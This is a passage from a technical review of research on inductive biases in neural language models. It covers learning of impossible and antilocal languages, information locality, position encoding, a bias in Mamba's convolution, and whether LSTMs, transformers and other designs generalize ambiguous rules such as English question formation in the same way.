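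They also question whether humans meet Bowers and Mitchell's standard. In a 2003 brain-imaging study by Musso and colleagues, adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Wang and Ma (2026) report in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* that, in the same study, Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in speech, became less active as people learned the impossible rules. The adults may have treated these rules as a puzzle, which Hunter suggests people can do in simple experiments. If so, equal performance need not mean equal biases, in people or in models.

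In a separate commentary on the same article, Kallini and Potts propose using the models as tools and treating both successes and failures as data. Researchers would compare models on pairs of possible and impossible languages, work out which biases explain the results, and relate these to human learning. They would then look for architectures, training texts and objectives that make models better at separating the possible language from the impossible one. Kallini and Potts suggest, for example, reducing a model's memory for earlier words, because many current models can in effect remember long passages perfectly.

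The dispute over whether models learn like humans does not settle whether models share a bias with each other, because they could share one that humans lack. For example, two transformers could both learn reversed text more easily than ordinary text, which no human does, and make the same errors because of it.

### Recognizing good sentences and producing them

A model that has a slightly higher perplexity on an impossible language may still have learned its grammar well. Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) tested this in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, using GPT-2-style models trained on altered versions of English. They tested the models on BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs like those in Xu and colleagues' grammar test. The models' performance declined only gradually as the languages became less natural.

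The difference was clearer when the models produced sentences. Those trained on impossible languages wrote substantially fewer good sentences, particularly at longer lengths. Janarthan and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why no such languages exist. Speakers who couldn't reliably produce long sentences would have trouble passing the language on, even if they could recognize its rules.

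The two results are compatible because errors accumulate when a model writes. In a perplexity test, the model predicts each word from the correct earlier words, but when it writes, it relies on the words it has already chosen. Suppose one model makes a sentence-ruining error on 1% of words and another on 2%. If the errors are independent, 90% of the first model's 10-word sentences will have no such error, compared with 82% of the second's. For 30-word sentences, the figures are 74% and 55%. A small difference in learning can therefore become a large difference in long texts, without any separate weakness in production.

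Two models that predict individual words almost identically may still write quite different long texts, because one different word changes the context for every later word. Janarthan and colleagues measured sentence quality but did not compare sentences from separately trained models.

### Which design has the preference

Wang and Ma compared GPT-2 and LSTMs directly, but trained only one model for each condition. They used ordinary English and two impossible versions of it. One reverses the sentence. The other adds "not" at the end if the sentence has an odd number of words and at the beginning if it has an even number, so "The girl is given cats" becomes "The girl is given cats not". They trained the models on 10,000 simple generated sentences and, separately, on BabyLM.

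The table shows GPT-2's average surprisal near the end of training, in nats.

| Training text | English | "Not" placed by counting | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simple sentences | 0.83 | 1.63 | 1.81 |
| BabyLM | 2.81 | 2.73 | 3.54 |

GPT-2 had more trouble with reversed English than with normal English, both on the simple sentences and on BabyLM. It had trouble with the counting rule only on the simple sentences. When trained on BabyLM, it did slightly better with the rule than with normal English. Wang and Ma describe the LSTMs' results as much closer together in every condition. This matches White and Cotterell's finding that LSTMs, unlike transformers, do about equally well on all word orders.

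With one run per condition, a difference between the designs could be due to chance, and Wang and Ma say that the experiment needs at least five runs of each. Some results also suggest that the conditions differed in more than word order. Reversing sentences does not raise the lowest average surprisal a model could reach, so it is unexpected that reversal more than doubled the surprisal of very simple sentences. The three GPT-2 runs on those sentences also appear to have differed in length, at about 141, 170 and 154 steps. An LSTM can have similar scores on all three languages because it learns all of them badly, so similar scores alone don't show that it has no bias.

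None of the other studies isolates the effect of architecture either. Yang, Ziv, Janarthan and their colleagues trained GPT-2 or similar models. So did Kallini and colleagues, who considered it too expensive to test several architectures. Mitchell and Bowers trained recurrent networks, but they used different text and a different test, so comparing their results with GPT-2's can't show what difference the architecture made. GPT-2 small is also tiny by current standards, and *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that larger models can learn impossible languages.

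Kallini and colleagues trained a second set of GPT-2 models without one component of the usual transformer, the explicit encoding of position, and the results supported their main findings. The preference for English therefore doesn't depend on that component, but it could still come from attention, the optimizer or the task of predicting the next word.

The researchers suggest that GPT-2 favours English because English tends to place words that help predict each other close together, and they attribute this preference to training on next-word prediction. LSTM language models are trained on the same task, so if the explanation is correct, they should have much the same preference as GPT-2, and the transformer architecture would not be the cause.

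## Finding which property of a language or a model causes the difficulty

Kallini and colleagues attribute GPT-2's preference to its training on next-word prediction combined with the information locality of English, in which words that help to predict each other stand close together. To test whether locality matters, researchers need a measure of it that doesn't also capture everything else that makes a language hard. They also need models that differ in one respect at a time, so that they can test the effect of next-word prediction.

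### Measuring locality

*Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (Someya, Svete and colleagues, 2025) proposed m-local entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol given only the m − 1 symbols before it. To compute it, one finds the entropy of the next symbol after each possible context of m − 1 symbols, then averages these entropies, weighted by how often each context occurs.

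Two invented languages show how it works. In both, a writer tosses a coin to choose between the letters a and b, and writes every result twice. In the doubled language, the two copies stand next to each other. In the interleaved language, the writer takes the tosses two at a time and writes each pair twice. The tosses a, b, b, a give:

| Language | Text |
|---|---|
| Doubled | aabbbbaa |
| Interleaved | ababbaba |

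In both languages, half the letters are fresh coin tosses, which carry one bit each, and the other half are copies, which carry none. Both therefore have the same entropy floor for a reader who sees the whole text from the start, an average of 0.5 bits per letter.

When m = 2, the reader sees one letter and has to guess the next. In the doubled language, the next letter is a copy half the time and a new toss otherwise. A new toss matches by chance half the time, so the next letter matches with probability 0.75, and the 2-local entropy is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or 0.81 bits. In the interleaved language, neighbouring letters always come from different tosses, so seeing one letter doesn't help and the 2-local entropy is 1 bit. With two letters of context, the figures are 0.69 and 0.81 bits. The interleaved language is less local at both context lengths, although it contains the same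 information.

### Altered newspaper text

Someya and colleagues applied this measure to about 200,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and 123 altered versions of them. They altered the sentences with reversals and shuffles like Kallini and colleagues', but used only those that preserve sentence length and the entropy floor. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on each of the 124 corpora, with five random seeds each. They estimated the local entropies by counting short word sequences.

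| Corpus | 2-local entropy | 4-local entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.67 | 2.92 |
| Reversed | 6.98 | 2.98 |
| Every other word first, then the rest | 7.87–7.91 | 3.74–3.76 |
| Shuffled in groups of 3 | 8.12 | 3.68 |
| Shuffled in groups of 7 | 8.47 | 4.03 |
| One fixed order for each sentence length | 8.77 | 4.60 |

Reversal barely changes local entropy, because neighbouring words remain neighbours. This could explain why Kallini and colleagues' reversed languages were much easier for GPT-2 than their shuffled ones.

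Corpora with higher local entropy were harder for the models. A linear fit on 4-local entropy accounted for 92.2% of the variation in the LSTM's average surprisal and 91.5% of the variation in the transformer's. The LSTM and the transformer therefore had much the same preference, as the explanation based on next-word prediction implies. The trend was the same on the BabyLM text.

These percentages exaggerate the evidence for locality. Of the 124 corpora, 120 are random variants of six kinds of shuffle, so the line mostly fits the differences between a few clusters. The shuffles that separate neighbours most also tend to have the most complicated rules, so a preference for short rules could produce the same trend.

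### Random automata

In the second experiment, Someya and colleagues generated strings from random probabilistic finite-state automata instead of using English or shuffles. Such an automaton has a fixed number of states. In each state, it either produces a symbol or ends the string, with set probabilities, and each symbol leads to a particular next state. Because the probabilities are known, they could compute the local entropy exactly and subtract the entropy floor from each model's average surprisal.

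They made 225 automata, 25 for each combination of 16, 24 or 32 states with 32, 48 or 64 symbols, and trained the models on 20,000 strings from each. Within each group of 25, they correlated local entropy with the model's distance from the true probabilities. The correlations were all positive but ranged from 0.12 to 0.70 for the LSTM and from 0.29 to 0.86 for the transformer. For 4-local entropy, the median correlation was 0.41 for the LSTM and 0.73 for the transformer, which correspond to 17% and 53% of the variation, far less than the 92% on newspaper text.

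The transformer had the higher correlation with 4-local entropy in all nine groups, the opposite of what one might guess from the two architectures. Someya and colleagues call their analysis correlational and say they have not found the mechanism.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (Borenstein, Svete and colleagues, 2024), looked at other properties of automata. They generated 2,100 random automata with 2 to 16 states and 2 to 16 symbols, then trained about 15,000 recurrent networks and 15,000 transformers of various sizes on strings from these automata. They used a regression to estimate how each property affects the divergence between the model and the automaton.

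One of the properties is the automaton's rank. Each state of an automaton has a list of scores, one per symbol, that determine the symbols' probabilities. The rank is the smallest number of basic lists from which every state's list can be built by scaling and adding. For example, if an automaton has 16 states and a rank of 2, all 16 lists can be built from the same two. Borenstein and colleagues proved that a language model can match an automaton exactly only if its internal representation contains at least as many numbers as the automaton's rank.

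The table shows the change in divergence, in bits, when a property increases by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| Property | Recurrent networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | +4.10 | +2.99 |
| Expected string length | +3.21 | +11.70 |
| Number of states | +0.68 | +0.60 |
| Number of symbols | +0.22 (not significant) | +2.10 |
| Number of transitions | +0.23 (not significant) | +0.64 |
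| Entropy of the automaton | −0.88 | −7.89 |
| Size of the model's representation | −0.63 | −2.76 |

High rank and long strings made learning harder for both designs, but a larger set of symbols had a significant effect only on transformers. If that difference is real, it is a better candidate for an effect of architecture than locality is.

The large effect of string length is harder to interpret. The divergence is a total for the whole string, so a model that loses 0.1 bits per symbol loses 1 bit on a 10-symbol string and 2 bits on a 20-symbol string, even if it has learned both languages equally well. Longer strings also tend to have more entropy, so the regression may have trouble separating the effects of length and entropy, which have opposite signs. Borenstein and colleagues also lacked the resources to tune the training settings for each language, which they note is particularly important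 for transformers. The transformers did worse overall, with a predicted divergence of 13.5 bits on an average automaton, compared with 8.7 for the recurrent networks.

### Languages without local clues

In these automata, short contexts help predict the next symbol to varying degrees. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, built languages in which short contexts do not help. They call a language k-antilocal if a block of k or fewer symbols gives no information about the next symbol. Formally, I(W; Cₙ) = 0 for every n up to k, where W is a symbol, Cₙ is the block of n symbols before it, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The interleaved coin language above is 1-antilocal because the previous letter alone does not help predict the next one, but the previous two together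 do.

Their method works for any k. It starts by sorting three-letter sequences into classes according to the steps between letters. With an alphabet of a, b and c that wraps around from c to a, the sequences abc, bca and cab belong together because each moves forward one letter at a time. The 27 sequences form nine classes of three. A sequence's class and first letter determine its other two letters.

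A 2-antilocal language needs three classes, for example:

- Class 1: abc, bca, cab
- Class 2: aaa, bbb, ccc
- Class 3: aba, bcb, cac

To make a short sentence, a program picks two sequences at random from each class and joins them:

| Class | Sequences picked | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bca, cab | bcacab |
| 2 | aaa, ccc | aaaccc |
| 3 | cac, aba | cacaba |

The control sentence places these three strings one after another, which gives bcacab aaaccc cacaba. The antilocal sentence takes the first letter of each string, then the second letter of each, and so on, which gives bac caa aac cca acb bca. (The spaces are only for readability.)

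In the antilocal sentence, the fourth letter is c because it belongs to class 1 and the first letter was b. The two letters in between come from other classes and do not affect it. Any three neighbouring letters come from three different classes, and within each class every letter is equally common in every position, so all 27 combinations are equally likely. A model therefore has to use the letter exactly three places back. In general, interleaving k + 1 classes puts related letters k + 1 places apart.

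Each antilocal sentence contains the same letters as its control in a different order, so the two languages have the same entropy floor. The experiment used six letters. One letter in three is random and determines the other two, so the floor is about one third of ln 6, or 0.596 nats per letter once each sentence's start and end markers are included. A model that guesses at random has an average surprisal of ln 6, or 1.79 nats per letter.

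McInnerney and colleagues built eight pairs of languages, for k from 1 to 8, with 100,000 sentences of about 1,000 letters in each language. They trained GPT-2 small on 80,000 of the sentences, using three random seeds per language.

Antilocality slowed GPT-2's learning but did not prevent it, since every model eventually came within 1% of the floor. The models learned the control languages fairly quickly, but on the antilocal languages they stayed at the level of random guessing for long periods before improving. The gap was largest during the first 5,000 training steps and generally lasted longer for higher k.

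McInnerney and colleagues suggest that the differences in final perplexity in earlier studies may therefore have had another cause, such as a shortage of long-distance dependencies in ordinary text. But those differences may still reflect differences in learning speed. The experiment gave every model time to catch up, because preliminary runs had shown that four passes through the data were enough for the hardest antilocal language. Real text has far more to learn, and training usually ends before a model reaches the lowest achievable perplexity. A pattern that takes longer to learn may then remain partly unlearned, which would raise the final perplexity.

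The controls remove differences in content, sentence length and entropy, but some differences remain. McInnerney and colleagues point out that only the antilocal languages have crossing dependencies. These languages also require the model to track a longer cycle. In a control sentence, the model only has to track whether a letter is the first, second or third of its sequence, and the class stays the same for a long stretch. In an antilocal sentence, the class changes with every letter, and the pattern repeats only after 3(k + 1) letters, which is 6 letters for k = 1 and 27 for k = 8. The delay could come from the distance between related letters, the longer cycle, or both.

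### Next-word prediction or position encoding

McInnerney and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeBERTa-v3, a masked transformer with 184 million parameters, which fills in hidden letters. It also reached nearly the best possible score on every language, but it learned the antilocal languages about as quickly as their controls. Both kinds of language took slightly longer to learn as k increased, presumably because a higher k requires more classes.

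DeBERTa uses attention, as GPT-2 does, and the related letters were just as far apart. Attention alone therefore does not make distant dependencies slow to learn. Someya and colleagues' LSTMs had a locality preference without attention, which suggests that attention isn't necessary for one either. GPT-2 and those LSTMs both predict the next word, so the training objective is a plausible cause.

But the masked task is also much easier on these languages. The training program hides 15% of the letters, and a hidden letter is unpredictable only if the other two letters of its sequence are also hidden, which happens about 2% of the time. For GPT-2, a third of the letters are unpredictable however well it learns.

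DeBERTa and GPT-2 also encode position differently. GPT-2 uses absolute encoding, which adds a marker for each word's place in the text to the word's representation. DeBERTa uses relative encoding, which represents the distance between two words and keeps this information separate from the words. Relative encoding can express "three places back" as a single relation, while a model with absolute encoding has to learn that place 10 goes with place 7, place 11 with place 8, and so on. This could slow GPT-2 down on distant dependencies for a reason unrelated to next-word prediction, but it doesn't by itself explain why GPT-2 learned the controls so quickly.

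Results from two other masked models, BERT and RoBERTa, support this concern. Both add position markers to the words as GPT-2 does, and neither ever did better than random guessing on these languages. McInnerney and colleagues chose DeBERTa for this reason. They suspect that BERT and RoBERTa begin by averaging all the letters in a sentence, and every sentence contains nearly the same mixture of letters. Masked training therefore isn't enough to make these languages easy. The model also needs something else, probably the right kind of position encoding.

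Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2025), in *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility*, changed only the position encoding. For each of seven languages, they trained versions of RoBERTa from scratch on 100 million lines of text, with absolute encoding, relative encoding or none. In all seven languages, the models with relative encoding learned faster and scored better than those with absolute encoding. With absolute encoding, the English and Hebrew models did not converge, and the Hungarian and Tamil models took longer to start improving. The models with no position encoding did much worse than the others.

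Changing the position encoding can thus cause a long delay even when the objective and the rest of the transformer stay the same. The researchers trained each of the 21 models once and did not fully tune the settings, so the failures in English and Hebrew may be weak evidence about those languages in particular. Most of the difference between the two encodings disappeared after further training on specific tasks.

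Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model that predicts the next letter but has DeBERTa's position encoding. The training objective would be the more likely cause if this model also learned antilocal languages slowly, and position encoding would be more likely if it learned them as fast as the controls. An LSTM would also be useful because it predicts the next letter without any position encoding, but its memory fades with distance, which could also slow its learning.

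### Building up from local statistics

A preference for local patterns may also come from the order in which networks discover structure. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) studies grammars with a fixed number of levels. Each symbol turns into two or three symbols on the level below, so a grammar with three levels produces sentences of 8 to 27 symbols. The network has to name the top symbol from the sentence, without seeing the levels in between.

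Parley and colleagues describe an algorithm that can recover the hidden levels from the bottom up:

1. It measures how strongly each pair of neighbouring symbols is associated with each top symbol.
2. It groups pairs that have the same pattern of associations. If a hidden symbol X can become "ab" or "cd", these two pairs have the same pattern, because the top symbol influences both only through X.
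3. It does the same for triples, after subtracting the associations that come from the pairs inside them.
4. It replaces each group with a hidden symbol and repeats the process one level higher, where symbols that were far apart in the sentence may now be neighbours.

The algorithm starts working once there are enough examples for the associations to stand out from random noise. Parley and colleagues calculated how the required number of examples should grow and compared it with the number that real networks needed. In one setting, the predicted number grows with the square of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary requires four times as many examples. Transformers and convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring symbols in small windows, both followed this prediction. In a harder setting with three levels, where the predicted number grows with the fifth power, convolutional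 networks again followed the prediction.

The architectures still differed in how much data they needed. With three levels, a network designed to mirror the grammar needed far fewer examples than a transformer, and an ordinary convolutional network fell in between. But the number of examples needed grew at the same rate in all three.

This agreement is indirect evidence that networks learn in a similar way to the algorithm. Parley and colleagues proved that the algorithm works for large vocabularies, but they only conjecture that ordinary training does something similar. Their task is also classification. For next-word prediction, they expect a model to detect longer-range associations as it gets more data.

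If language models learn in this order, an antilocal language leaves them nothing to learn in the first step, because pairs of neighbouring letters contain no information. This fits GPT-2's long periods of random guessing. The languages are still learnable, probably because each dependency connects individual letters at a fixed distance. The model only has to find the right distance, without first working out some combination of many letters.

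Models trained on real text also appear to learn short-range patterns first. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared models' predictions during training with simple word counts. The predictions first came to resemble the overall frequencies of words, then their frequencies given the previous word, then given the previous two, and so on. Transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models (a modern kind of recurrent network) all went through these phases. So did transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and models trained on two different collections of text. The researchers suggest that the task of predicting the next word encourages this, since a word that often follows a certain phrase is likely to do so again.

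### A bias traced to one part of Mamba

Some biases come from a particular component. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces one bias in Mamba, a state-space model, to a short convolution. The convolution blends each token with the three before it, then passes the result to the state-space part, which carries a summary of earlier tokens forward. Each of the four positions has its own learned weights, so "1234" and "4321" produce different blends.

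To test the effect, Chen and colleagues used a task in which the training data don't determine one of the answers. The tokens 1 to 4 stand for operations on a number, and two in a row normally mean that both operations apply. Suppose 3 means "add 5" and 4 means "add 2". The pair 34 would normally add 7, but the experimenters give it an exceptional meaning, such as "add 1", and leave the pair 43 out of the training data. A model could treat 43 as an ordinary combination and add 7, or as the mirror image of 34 and add 1.

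Mamba strongly preferred the ordinary combination, except when its initial weights were large, in which case it learned neither answer. Earlier work had found that transformers can learn either, depending on the size of their initial weights. Chen and colleagues then looked for the component responsible:

- They blocked the connections in the state-space part that carry the number and the operations to later tokens. The answers hardly changed, so this part was not supplying the information.
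- They replaced the output of the convolution with its output for a sentence that contained 43. The model then nearly always gave the answer for 43, whatever the original pair was.
- They set all the convolution's weights to 1, so that it no longer distinguished 34 from 43. The model now preferred the mirror-image answer.
- They added a convolution to a transformer. It came to prefer the ordinary combination and had trouble learning the mirror-image one. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, apparently by mistake.)

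A second task required the model to match a sequence of three numbers with the same sequence in reverse. A transformer solved the task, but Mamba got every training example right and did no better than chance on new ones. Mamba also did well once Chen and colleagues let the tokens bypass the convolution and added position encoding. Because they made both changes at once, this result doesn't separate their effects. In the first task, position encoding alone moved one Mamba model towards the mirror-image answer.

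These experiments are much stronger evidence about cause than the comparison of GPT-2 with DeBERTa. Making Mamba's convolution weights uniform removed the preference, and adding a convolution to a transformer introduced it, so "Mamba" and "transformer" are not the right categories for this bias. But the models were small, the tasks were artificial, and the size of the initial weights also mattered. Chen and colleagues don't know whether the bias persists in large Mamba models or in models that combine Mamba with attention.

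### Biases that several designs share

The preference for locality appears in both LSTMs and transformers, so neither architecture alone can explain it. It may come from something they share, such as next-word prediction, or it may have a different cause in each, such as fading memory in LSTMs and position encoding in transformers.

Such a bias can still make models agree. Suppose the nearest words in a passage suggest the wrong continuation, and only a much earlier word shows the right one. If a transformer and an LSTM both rely too heavily on nearby words, both may choose the wrong continuation. A user who replaced one of two transformers with an LSTM to get an independent check would gain little. A researcher who compared the two designs would find no effect of architecture and might wrongly conclude that inductive bias did not contribute to the agreement. On an open question like the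 meaning of 43, however, the bias in Mamba's convolution would tend to make Mamba models agree with each other and disagree with any transformer that had learned the mirror-image answer.

Michaelov and colleagues provide some direct evidence of agreement across designs. They trained six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models, each with 130 to 169 million parameters, and compared the log-probabilities the models gave to tens of thousands of words in sentences from the web. From the 80th training step onwards, the correlations were at least 0.93, even between models of different designs.

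Shared bias could produce correlations this high, but so could shared data, because all three designs learned from the same text in the same order. Accuracy also raises the correlations, since any good model gives a common word a higher probability than a rare one. Correlating the models' residuals would help separate these causes, but nobody can compute residuals for web text.

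## Testing whether a shared bias produces the same answers

Most of the experiments so far measure how easily models learn a language, but two models can learn the same languages easily and still answer differently. A more direct test is to train models on examples that fit two rules, then ask questions for which the rules give different answers. Chen and colleagues' question about the missing pair 43 was a test of this kind. Since the training examples don't favour either answer, separately trained models that keep choosing the same one must have something in common besides those examples.

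### Two rules for forming a question

English questions, which linguists use to distinguish phrase structure from counting, are also the usual test case here. The structural rule moves the auxiliary that belongs to the main clause, while the first-auxiliary rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Both turn "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" into "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?", but they disagree about "The dog that can swim will bark":

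| Rule | Question |
|---|---|
| Structural | Will the dog that can swim bark? |
| First auxiliary | Can the dog that swim will bark? |

Children learning English adopt the structural rule, although they may hear very few sentences that contradict the other one. Chomsky took this as evidence that people are born with a preference for rules based on structure.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, gave neural networks the same problem. They generated sentences from a small grammar with 75 words. A marker at the end of each sentence showed whether the network should copy it or turn it into a question. Some of the sentences to copy had a relative clause on the subject, as in "The dog that can swim will bark", but none of the sentences to turn into questions did, so the training questions fitted both rules. After training, the networks had to form questions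 from sentences with such a clause, for which the two rules give different results.

Most networks rarely produced a complete question that matched either rule, because they cut sentences short or confused similar words. McCoy and colleagues therefore looked only at the first word of each question, which was nearly always one of the two auxiliaries. In the example above, "will" would indicate the structural rule and "can" the first-auxiliary rule.

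### The rules that recurrent networks choose

Each network had an encoder, which processed the input sentence, and a decoder, which produced the output. McCoy and colleagues compared simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have gates like an LSTM but no separate memory. They also varied the decoder's access to the input. Without attention, the decoder receives only the encoder's final state. Location-based attention selects input positions without using their content, while content-based attention takes the content into account.

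They trained 100 networks of each kind on the same examples, changing the starting weights and the order of the examples each time. The table shows the median share of questions that began with the structurally correct auxiliary.

| Network | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | failed on ordinary sentences | 43% | 64% |
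| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

These scores limit how often two networks can disagree, because there are only two likely answers. Half of the LSTMs with location-based attention chose the structural auxiliary at most about 5% of the time. Even if two of them broke the first-auxiliary rule on entirely different sentences, they would still begin with the same word about 90% of the time, and that word would usually be wrong. GRUs with the same kind of attention usually chose the other word. The grammar and training examples were the same for both, so neither can explain the difference, and in this case the design affects which error a group of models shares.

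Part of the difference comes from whether the network limits the values it stores. A GRU keeps the values in its state between −1 and 1, while the values in an LSTM's memory can keep growing, which makes it easier for the LSTM to count positions in a sentence. When McCoy and colleagues limited the values in the LSTM's memory, its median rose from 5% to 43%. When they removed the limit from the GRU, its median fell from 78% to 54%.

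In other designs, the choice depends largely on chance. For simple recurrent networks with content-based attention, the share of structural answers ranged from 17% to 90% across the 100 runs. The two networks at these extremes have the same design and learned from the same examples, but they would begin a question with the same word at most 27% of the time.

The designs' preferences on questions did not carry over to a second task, in which the networks had to change past-tense sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" to the present. The verb could agree with its subject, which gives "swims", or with the nearest noun, which gives "swim", and the training examples fitted both rules. All eight combinations that had learned the ordinary sentences chose the nearest noun, with median rates of only 0% to 4% for agreement with the subject. GRUs and LSTMs with location-based attention, which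 had disagreed about questions, now made the same mistake. Checking the LSTM's answers against the GRU's would therefore catch many errors on questions but almost none on changes of tense.

The only networks that chose the structural rule on both tasks had the correct grammatical tree of every sentence built into their computation. Even in these networks, the preference determined which rule they learned only when the training data fit both rules. When McCoy and colleagues added examples that fit only one rule for forming questions, both the tree-based networks and ordinary GRUs without attention learned that rule perfectly, whichever it was.

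### One hundred runs on a handful of examples

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, came closer to measuring agreement directly. They trained each design 100 times on very small sets of examples and reported how many runs followed a given rule on every test question. Any two runs that follow the same rule on every question give identical answers.

In the first task, the only training example turned 40 *a*'s into 40 *b*'s. A network could learn to write one *b* for each *a*, or to write 40 *b*'s whatever the input. In the second, 20 *a*'s became 40 *b*'s, so a network could double the number, add 20 or always write 40. The third had four examples, such as aaaabaaaa becoming *b*, which fitted both "write the middle letter" and "write the fifth letter". The test strings had other lengths, so the rules gave different answers. In aaaaabaaaaa, for example, the middle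 letter is *b* but the fifth is *a*. The table shows the most common of these rules for each design and the share of runs that followed it perfectly.

| Training examples | LSTM with attention | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 *a*'s become 40 *b*'s | One *b* per *a*: 99% | Always 40: over 97% | Always 40: over 90% |
| 20 *a*'s become 40 *b*'s | Double: 98% | Always 40: 100% | Always 40: 100% |
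| Middle or fifth letter | Middle: 30% | Middle: 69% | Fifth: 100% |

In the first task, 99 of the 100 LSTMs followed the same rule, so at least 98% of the possible pairs of LSTMs gave identical answers to every question. Nearly all the transformers also agreed with each other, but on a different rule. Every network was trained on the same example, so the example can't explain why the two designs differed. Which designs agreed also depended on the task. Transformers agreed with convolutional networks on the first two tasks but not on the third, where the transformers leaned the same way as LSTMs.

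The rule a network learns can also depend on the length of the training example. When the single example turned 10 *a*'s into 20 *b*'s, 95% of the LSTMs without attention learned to add 10. When it turned 20 *a*'s into 40 *b*'s, 94% learned to double. Each example fits both doubling and adding a constant. Models with the same architecture can therefore agree almost completely when trained on the same data but learn a different rule from other data. Transformers and convolutional networks learned to write a constant number of *b*'s regardless of input length, whichever example they were trained on.

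Kharitonov and Chaabouni also measured how easily each design learns a rule. They revealed the answers to the test questions a few at a time, retrained the network after each step, and added up its surprisal at the new answers. On the third task, LSTMs without attention had a total surprisal of 31 nats when the answers followed the middle-letter rule and 62 when they followed the fifth-letter rule. The middle-letter rule was therefore easier for them to learn, but only 5 of the 100 runs had followed it on every question before seeing any answers. This suggests that a shared bias toward learning one rule more easily may be too weak to make models give the same answers.

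These results come from networks trained for 3,000 passes over one or a few examples. Large language models are trained on far more text, so the closest comparison is with how they learn rare constructions, for which even a very large corpus provides little evidence.

### Transformers with and without stacks

In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) repeated the question test with newer designs, including transformers with the kinds of stack that El-Naggar and colleagues used to test word order. They added a similar test with German questions, a version of the tense task, and a task that turns active sentences into passive ones. In the passive task, the structural rule moves the object to the front, while the competing rule moves the second noun phrase there.

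All models had about 200,000 parameters and learned from 100,000 examples per task, with five runs per design. They learned to predict the next word in a sequence made of a sentence followed by its transformed version. Almost none of the recurrent networks learned to transform even ordinary sentences. DuSell and Cotterell think a fixed-size state can't hold enough of the input to copy it accurately. The useful comparison is therefore between transformers with and without a stack.

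The table shows the average probability of a structurally correct choice at the key word, with the standard deviation across the five runs in brackets.

| Task | Transformer | Transformer with nondeterministic stack |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | 65% (25) | 73% (15) |
| German questions | 87% (26) | 100% (0) |
| Verb tense | 15% (15) | 48% (15) |
| Passive | 53% (34) | 61% (46) |

The five transformers with stacks must have agreed almost completely on the first word of the German questions. Their average of 61% on the passive task is misleading, because a standard deviation of 46 points is possible only if most runs chose the structural answer either almost always or almost never. Two of these transformers could therefore give the same answers on one task and opposite answers on another, despite having the same design and training examples.

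Ordinary transformers also favoured the structural rule on German questions and the nearest noun on verb tense. McCoy and colleagues' recurrent networks also favoured the nearest noun on verb tense, so this mistake is not specific to one architecture. Adding a stack raised the average on all four tasks, but the improvements on English questions and the passive could be due to chance, because there were only five runs and their results varied widely.

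Models that agree on the first word may still disagree about the rest of the question. On the English questions, the ordinary transformers gave the complete structural answer an average probability of 0.5% and the complete first-auxiliary answer 11%. The remaining 88% or so went to sentences that follow neither rule. Transformers with a nondeterministic stack gave the complete structural answer an average probability of 32%.

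### Training choices that change the rule

Studies disagree about whether LSTMs follow the order of words, as McCoy and colleagues found, or lean towards structure, as Kharitonov and Chaabouni found. The tasks differ, but Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the disagreement to dropout, which they set to 0.5 and McCoy and colleagues set to 0.1. When Kharitonov and Chaabouni lowered their rate, the networks shifted towards the linear rule, which is based on word order. Dropout is a training setting, so a researcher who compared only these two studies might have mistaken its effect for an effect of architecture.

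The length of training matters too. DuSell and Cotterell list scores from a 2023 study by Murty and colleagues, in which transformers began English questions with the structurally correct auxiliary about 34% of the time. The figure rose to about 92% when training continued long after performance on ordinary sentences had stopped improving. Two copies of such a transformer, one stopped early and one late, would often give different answers despite similar scores on ordinary sentences.

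Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, tested whether the training objective might explain why transformers ever prefer the structural rule, since nothing in the architecture favours hierarchical structure. They kept the architecture fixed and trained transformers from scratch on five objectives, including predicting the next word, converting one sequence into another and filling in blanks. According to DuSell and Cotterell, the transformers trained on next-word prediction chose the structurally correct auxiliary about 75% of the time after extended training. An effect of the objective, like the preference for locality, could make models of different designs agree.

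When the examples for a task fit more than one rule, other training data can also determine which rule a network learns. In McCoy and colleagues' tense task, GRUs without attention chose the structural answer only 4% of the time. The researchers then trained new GRUs on the tense and question tasks together. The question examples fitted only the structural rule, and the tense sentences had added auxiliaries, as in "my zebras by the yak do read". The tense examples still fitted both rules, but the new networks chose the structural answer 99% of the time.

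McCoy and colleagues doubt that the networks had learned a general preference for structure. The question data included sentences in which a verb agreed with a distant subject, and the networks could have copied the pattern from those. For agreement between models, the size of the change matters more than the source of the pattern. Two networks of the same design could give opposite answers because one corpus contains a few helpful sentences that the other lacks. DuSell and Cotterell likewise expect the effect of their stacks to depend on the data, and cite a 2025 study by Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs*.

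### Identical transformers that disagree

Models can disagree about a rule even when they share nearly everything. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started from one copy of BERT already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it further 100 separate times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs used the same examples and differed only in the order of those examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

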